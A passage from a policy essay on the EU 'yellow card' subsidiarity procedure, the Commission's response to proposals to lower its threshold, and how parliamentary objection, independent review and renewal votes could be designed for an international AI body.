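The Commission opposes a lower threshold, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. The Commission's reply to the resolution, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), adds that formal changes to the procedure would need a new treaty. The Commission would rather hear from national parliaments while it is still preparing a proposal. It also says that Parliament and the Council may be able to deal with objections more efficiently than the Commission could by formally changing its proposal.

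The Commission is right that the treaties set the thresholds, but it has already made the procedure easier for parliaments without changing them. It doesn't count 20 December to 10 January towards the eight weeks parliaments have to object, and it promises a joint, more comprehensive reply once objections reach seven votes. It could also promise to review any proposal that attracts 14 votes.

Such a promise would have made no difference in 2024 or 2025, when no proposal got more than six votes. For AI, it would be more useful to give national parliaments another chance to object when negotiators add major new powers. The European Parliament wants the subsidiarity assessment extended to changes made in negotiations, but the Commission says this is the legislators' responsibility. The legislators could take it on voluntarily, though this would cause some delay.

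### A similar check on an international AI body

An international AI body would need a different procedure, because its members would have less in common and some of its decisions would be urgent. The body should send draft rules and the evidence for them directly to national parliaments, which otherwise depend on what their governments choose to pass on. Small parliaments would also need independent advice. The Dutch lower house is testing one model, in which two academics assess, at a very early stage, how an EU proposal would affect the Netherlands.

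In the EU, the Commission reviews its own proposal after a yellow card, and it has never conceded that a proposal breached subsidiarity. Parliaments' objections to an AI body's measures should instead go to a panel independent of that body. Parliaments should also be able to object that a measure goes too far, since a dispute over a model evaluation will rarely be only about which level should decide.

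An emergency halt can't wait eight weeks, but a fixed number of objections afterwards should trigger an independent review before anyone can renew it.

Under the early warning system, a proposal goes ahead unless enough parliaments object, so a parliament too busy to review it in effect consents. Regular renewal votes would reverse that default for the international body's strongest powers, which would expire unless renewed. A useful power could lapse through neglect, so each vote should take place at least a year before the expiry date.

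Even a good procedure for parliamentary objections would work only in countries whose legislatures can oppose their governments. China's legislature doesn't do so in practice, so a treaty that gave it a vote would mostly give the Chinese government a second vote. The treaty would therefore also need limits that don't depend on parliaments, such as narrow powers and automatic expiry dates.
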